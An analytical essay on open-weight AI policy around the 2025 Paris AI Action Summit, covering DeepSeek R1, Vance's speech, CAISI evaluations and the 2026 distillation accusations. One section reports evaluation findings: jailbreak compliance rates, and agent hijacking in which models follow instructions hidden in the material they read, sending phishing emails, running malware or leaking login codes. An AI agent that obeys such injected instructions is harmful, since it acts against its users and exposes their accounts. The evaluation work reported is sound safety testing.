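The phrase is weak because the statement does not define "open", which could mean anything from downloadable weights to a model with published code and training data. The words about countries' frameworks also leave each government free to restrict open models under its own laws, and nobody promises to release or fund a model. Later passages support "openness and transparency" and digital public goods in general terms.

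It is unclear whether the clause predates R1. Transformer published a draft of 30 January, ten days after R1's release, that contains the clause. The European Commission had shown EU delegations an earlier draft on 14 January, six days before the release, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). That note does not reproduce the earlier draft. The clause stayed unchanged in the final version, although Hersey (2025) reported for MLex on 4 February that the drafters had again scaled back their ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance.

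The clause would probably have been in the Paris statement even without R1. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024 and which the statement cites, already counted open AI models among digital public goods. France also had its own reasons to favour openness. Its best-known AI developer, Mistral AI, had made its name with open-weight models, and the French press kit advertises a "unique open source ecosystem". OpenUK's *AI Action Summit Report* (2025) describes an open-source AI summit in Paris on 22 January, two days after R1's release, which introduced Lucie, a language model funded by the French government. The organisers must have planned that event well before R1 came out.

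R1 made openness easier to defend in Paris. OpenUK, which campaigns for open technology, repeats an anecdote that speakers at Bletchley said "open source" only twice, while speakers in Paris used the term continuously. Open-source work also attracted funding. The partnership Current AI announced $400 million from the French government and other funders, partly for open-source tools, in *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The ROOST project received about $30 million to build open-source safety tools. Before the summit, Chappaz had described plans for a foundation to support open-source AI, with a target of €2.5 billion over five years.

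### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

The sharpest public disagreement about open models came at a side event run by the Tony Blair Institute, where Fu Ying, the former Chinese diplomat who promoted CnAISDA in Paris, shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who had led the international report on AI safety. She thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which was about 400 pages.

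Fu argued that building AI on open foundations was the most effective way to stop it causing harm, because more people could find and fix problems. She said the American giants' lack of transparency, by contrast, "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that open models were also available to criminals, but conceded that "from a safety point of view" problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*.

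*Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025), from the university centre where Fu works, gives much the same account, including Bengio's objection. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), an edited version of her remarks, Fu accepts that open source "carries risks" but maintains that in practice people discover its vulnerabilities sooner.

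Her argument comes from ordinary software, where anyone can read open code and repair it, and it applies only partly to AI. Outsiders can freely test an open-weight model and study its internals, but they can't read billions of parameters as they would read code. Repairs are a bigger problem, because a developer can release a corrected version but can't remove the faulty one from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

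Bengio's worry follows from the same freedom, because a researcher who can modify a model to study it can also share it with someone who wants to remove its safety training. Both views can therefore be right, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. If the worst it can do is write convincing spam, the extra scrutiny may well do more good than the misuse does harm. If it could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, a single malicious user might do more harm than all the good that comes from honest users finding faults. R1 increased both the benefits and the risks, because people could now download a model close to the best closed ones.

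### Open-weight models in late 2026

According to Pajot, R1 was the leading open model at the beginning of 2025, ahead of Meta's Llama 3. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese, but are some months behind the strongest closed models from American companies.

Western companies are trying to win customers back. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models.

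Europe's main entry comes from Mistral. In late October it released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web (October 2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. This gives Europeans a large model of their own to run and modify, which is close to what Macron and Chappaz wanted from a third way. At one byte per parameter, though, Large 4 takes up about a terabyte of memory, so most users will have to rent capacity in a data centre.

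## Vance's warning against partnering with authoritarian regimes

US Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit for about fifteen minutes on its second day, 11 February. He began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and he spent most of his time on regulation, energy and jobs. His warning about authoritarian regimes took less than two minutes. It relied on a comparison with cheap cameras and 5G equipment, which fits DeepSeek's free app fairly well but a downloaded copy of R1 much less well.

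### The argument in the speech

In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), the warning has four steps:

1. Some authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, capture foreign data and create propaganda.
2. The United States will block this. It will protect its AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to extend those protections.
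3. Partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term". Subsidised cameras and 5G equipment showed that the buyer ends up chained to "an authoritarian master" that seeks to seize its information infrastructure.
4. A deal that seems too good to be true has a hidden price: "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product".

A foreign government's misuse of AI is a good reason not to sell it advanced chips, but not in itself a reason to avoid buying from that country. Vance's argument against buying relies on his examples of cameras and 5G equipment, because the seller may keep some control over such equipment after the sale. His advice to other governments therefore depends on how closely AI models resemble this equipment.

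Earlier in the speech, Vance had offered the United States as an alternative. He said his administration wanted America to be "the partner of choice" for countries expanding their use of AI, and wanted to partner with everyone in the room. But he also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, so other countries would mostly be customers. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. The Associated Press described a "widening three-way rift" over AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

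### Whether he meant China and DeepSeek

Vance did not name China, but he almost certainly meant it. Washington had spent years urging its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, and Chinese companies were also the main targets of its restrictions on foreign surveillance cameras. AFP called his warning a "thinly veiled shot at China" in a report carried by Space Daily.

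It is less clear that he meant DeepSeek. The company's app was free and had been in the news for two weeks, and OpenAI reportedly suspected the company of copying American models, so his remarks about theft and free products would have brought DeepSeek to mind. But American officials had made much the same case against Huawei long before R1, and Vance's examples were all hardware. "Heavily subsidized" is also an odd description of DeepSeek, which grew out of its founder's hedge fund. His speechwriters probably knew the audience would think of DeepSeek, but that is a guess.

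### Replies from Beijing, Macron and Chinese attendees

An AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Vance's remarks the next day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China took AI security seriously, wanted AI technologies to be "open-sourced", and opposed "overstretching the concept of national security". He didn't dispute that the remarks were about China, and he didn't address surveillance or censorship. The ministry published the exchange in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*. Open models are a partial answer to Vance, because their developer can't easily keep control of them, but Guo didn't develop the point.

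Macron, who was promoting his "third way" between the two powers, defended regulation. "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress," he said, arguing that confidence in the technology would be key to its success, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. European officials had reason to doubt the American offer. The Biden administration had restricted exports of AI chips to some EU member states, and the EU was still pressing Trump to lift the limits. Trump had also announced 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium the day before the speech.

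Vance's criticism of Europe shocked some of the Chinese attendees, according to Geopolitechs. Many had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. Some now saw an opening for China to work with the EU, but most doubted it because China and the EU differ so much in ideology and policy. Some Chinese experts also worried that continued exclusion would push China to build its own AI governance system in opposition to the West.

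### The app and the 5G comparison

A telephone company that buys 5G equipment depends on the manufacturer for years of repairs and software updates, and its customers' traffic runs through that equipment. Replacing it is slow and expensive. When Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, it gave operators until the end of 2027 to do so.

DeepSeek's hosted app shares some features with the technology Vance warned about. Users' questions go to servers in China, where the authorities can demand data from companies, and DeepSeek can change the model at any time. The proverb about free products also applies, though it applies equally to many American apps. The main difference from the technology Vance described is that users can switch to another chatbot in minutes.

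Several governments acted against DeepSeek's app in early 2025, two of them before Vance spoke. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company argued that European law did not apply to it. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on 4 February. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February on the privacy regulator's advice and restored them in late April. The Italian and Korean measures concerned the app's handling of personal data and did not stop anyone from running R1 on a private server.

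American legislators went further in April. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee objected that the app sent data to China and that the underlying model censored its answers. Only the censorship objection applies to someone who runs the model on their own computer.

### What remains when the model runs locally

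Someone who runs R1 on their own machines doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything, and can even disconnect the computer from the internet. But the model's weights can still contain censorship and security weaknesses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published tests of both on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

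CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using the company's online service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results are therefore directly relevant to running the models locally.

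| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to send out two-factor login codes in hijacking tests | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Echoed misleading Communist Party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Echoed misleading Communist Party narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Solved cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |

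The hijacking result is the most worrying for a business. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, may follow malicious instructions in the material it reads. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the instructions are in the material the agent reads. Part of the gap may be due to age, since GPT-5 came out about ten weeks after R1-0528.

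A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The gap in resistance to jailbreaks matters to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, but it is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST noted in a later evaluation.

Censorship varies with language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as censored in Chinese, where it agreed with roughly 26% of the party's talking points. In English the figure was 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic it was minimal. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with those from September, but they suggest that a Chinese model could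 look nearly uncensored to a buyer who tests it only in a European language.

In the same evaluation, CAISI measured R1 at 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software. That is about half the 49.2% DeepSeek had published. On the science test GPQA, CAISI's score of 72.6% was close to DeepSeek's 71.5%. CAISI later acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in set-up, so the gap is not good evidence that DeepSeek exaggerated.

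CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the September results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that the tests left out DeepSeek's V3.2, released that same week. But CAISI has since published results that suit Washington less well. According to NIST, publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Poor resistance to hijacking is therefore a fault of particular models rather than of Chinese models in general, and buyers can test for it.

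CAISI's findings on price have also changed. In September 2025 it found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's low list prices. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, though about eight months behind the best American models in ability. For someone who downloads such a model, the hidden drawback in Vance's proverb is mostly the work of testing and securing it.

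The 5G comparison is weakest on dependence. DeepSeek can't withdraw or switch off a downloaded copy of R1, although users who want better models must rely on DeepSeek or a rival to keep releasing them. Foreign customers of a hosted American model are more exposed to losing access, as Europeans found in June 2026 when the US government tightened access to Anthropic's most advanced systems. A developer could in principle hide a deliberate flaw among a model's billions of parameters, where it would be hard to find, but CAISI's key findings on DeepSeek do not include one.

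### The American AI Action Plan

Vance mentioned in Paris that the administration was preparing an AI action plan. The White House published it in July 2025, and it turned his offer of partnership into a policy of exporting American AI. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would help industry put together "full-stack" export packages of chips, models, software and applications for allies and partners, so that they would not turn to America's rivals. The plan also called for tighter enforcement of export controls and required the CAISI evaluations of Chinese models.

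The plan also encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, on the grounds that such models could become global standards in business and research. In Paris, Vance had treated cheap foreign technology mainly as a trap. The plan's support for open models implies that a free, downloadable model can win users on its merits, and that a warning alone would not keep them from using Chinese ones.

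Many developers chose Chinese models anyway. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. A year later, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The figures come from *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-sensitive than most, so they may not be typical.

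### The distillation accusations of 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added detail to Vance's charge that authoritarian regimes had "stolen" AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say the companies got around geographic restrictions through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They regard distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, and call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data.

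The release dates weaken the case against R1 itself. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, came out after R1. The agencies may have been counting later versions such as R1-0528 and V3.1. OpenAI's o1, which R1 was built to rival, is not on the list. In the advisory, the agencies accuse DeepSeek of targeting reasoning, but the specific skills they list are mostly in areas such as legal work, writing and agent tasks, whereas R1 was strongest in mathematics and programming.

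DeepSeek's account leaves room for some indirect copying. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of that training. These statements do not establish where all the data for the later fine-tuning came from.

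China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It said distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide and accused the United States of double standards. In July it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The comparison is not quite fair, because DeepSeek's licence lets anyone distil R1, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competitors. But breaking a company's terms of use isn't necessarily theft, and distillation is not in itself illegal.

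American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against real intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official and appears in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

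In the same report, an American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. Such examples show that distillation is common and useful, but they do not establish how much of the progress it accounts for.

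How much Chinese developers depend on American output matters for American policy. If they depend on it heavily, blocking their access would widen the gap, and they would also slow down if American companies did. If most of their ability is homegrown, neither a block nor an American slowdown would hold them back for long. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to fix. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could also hurt China by stifling original work and leaving developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.
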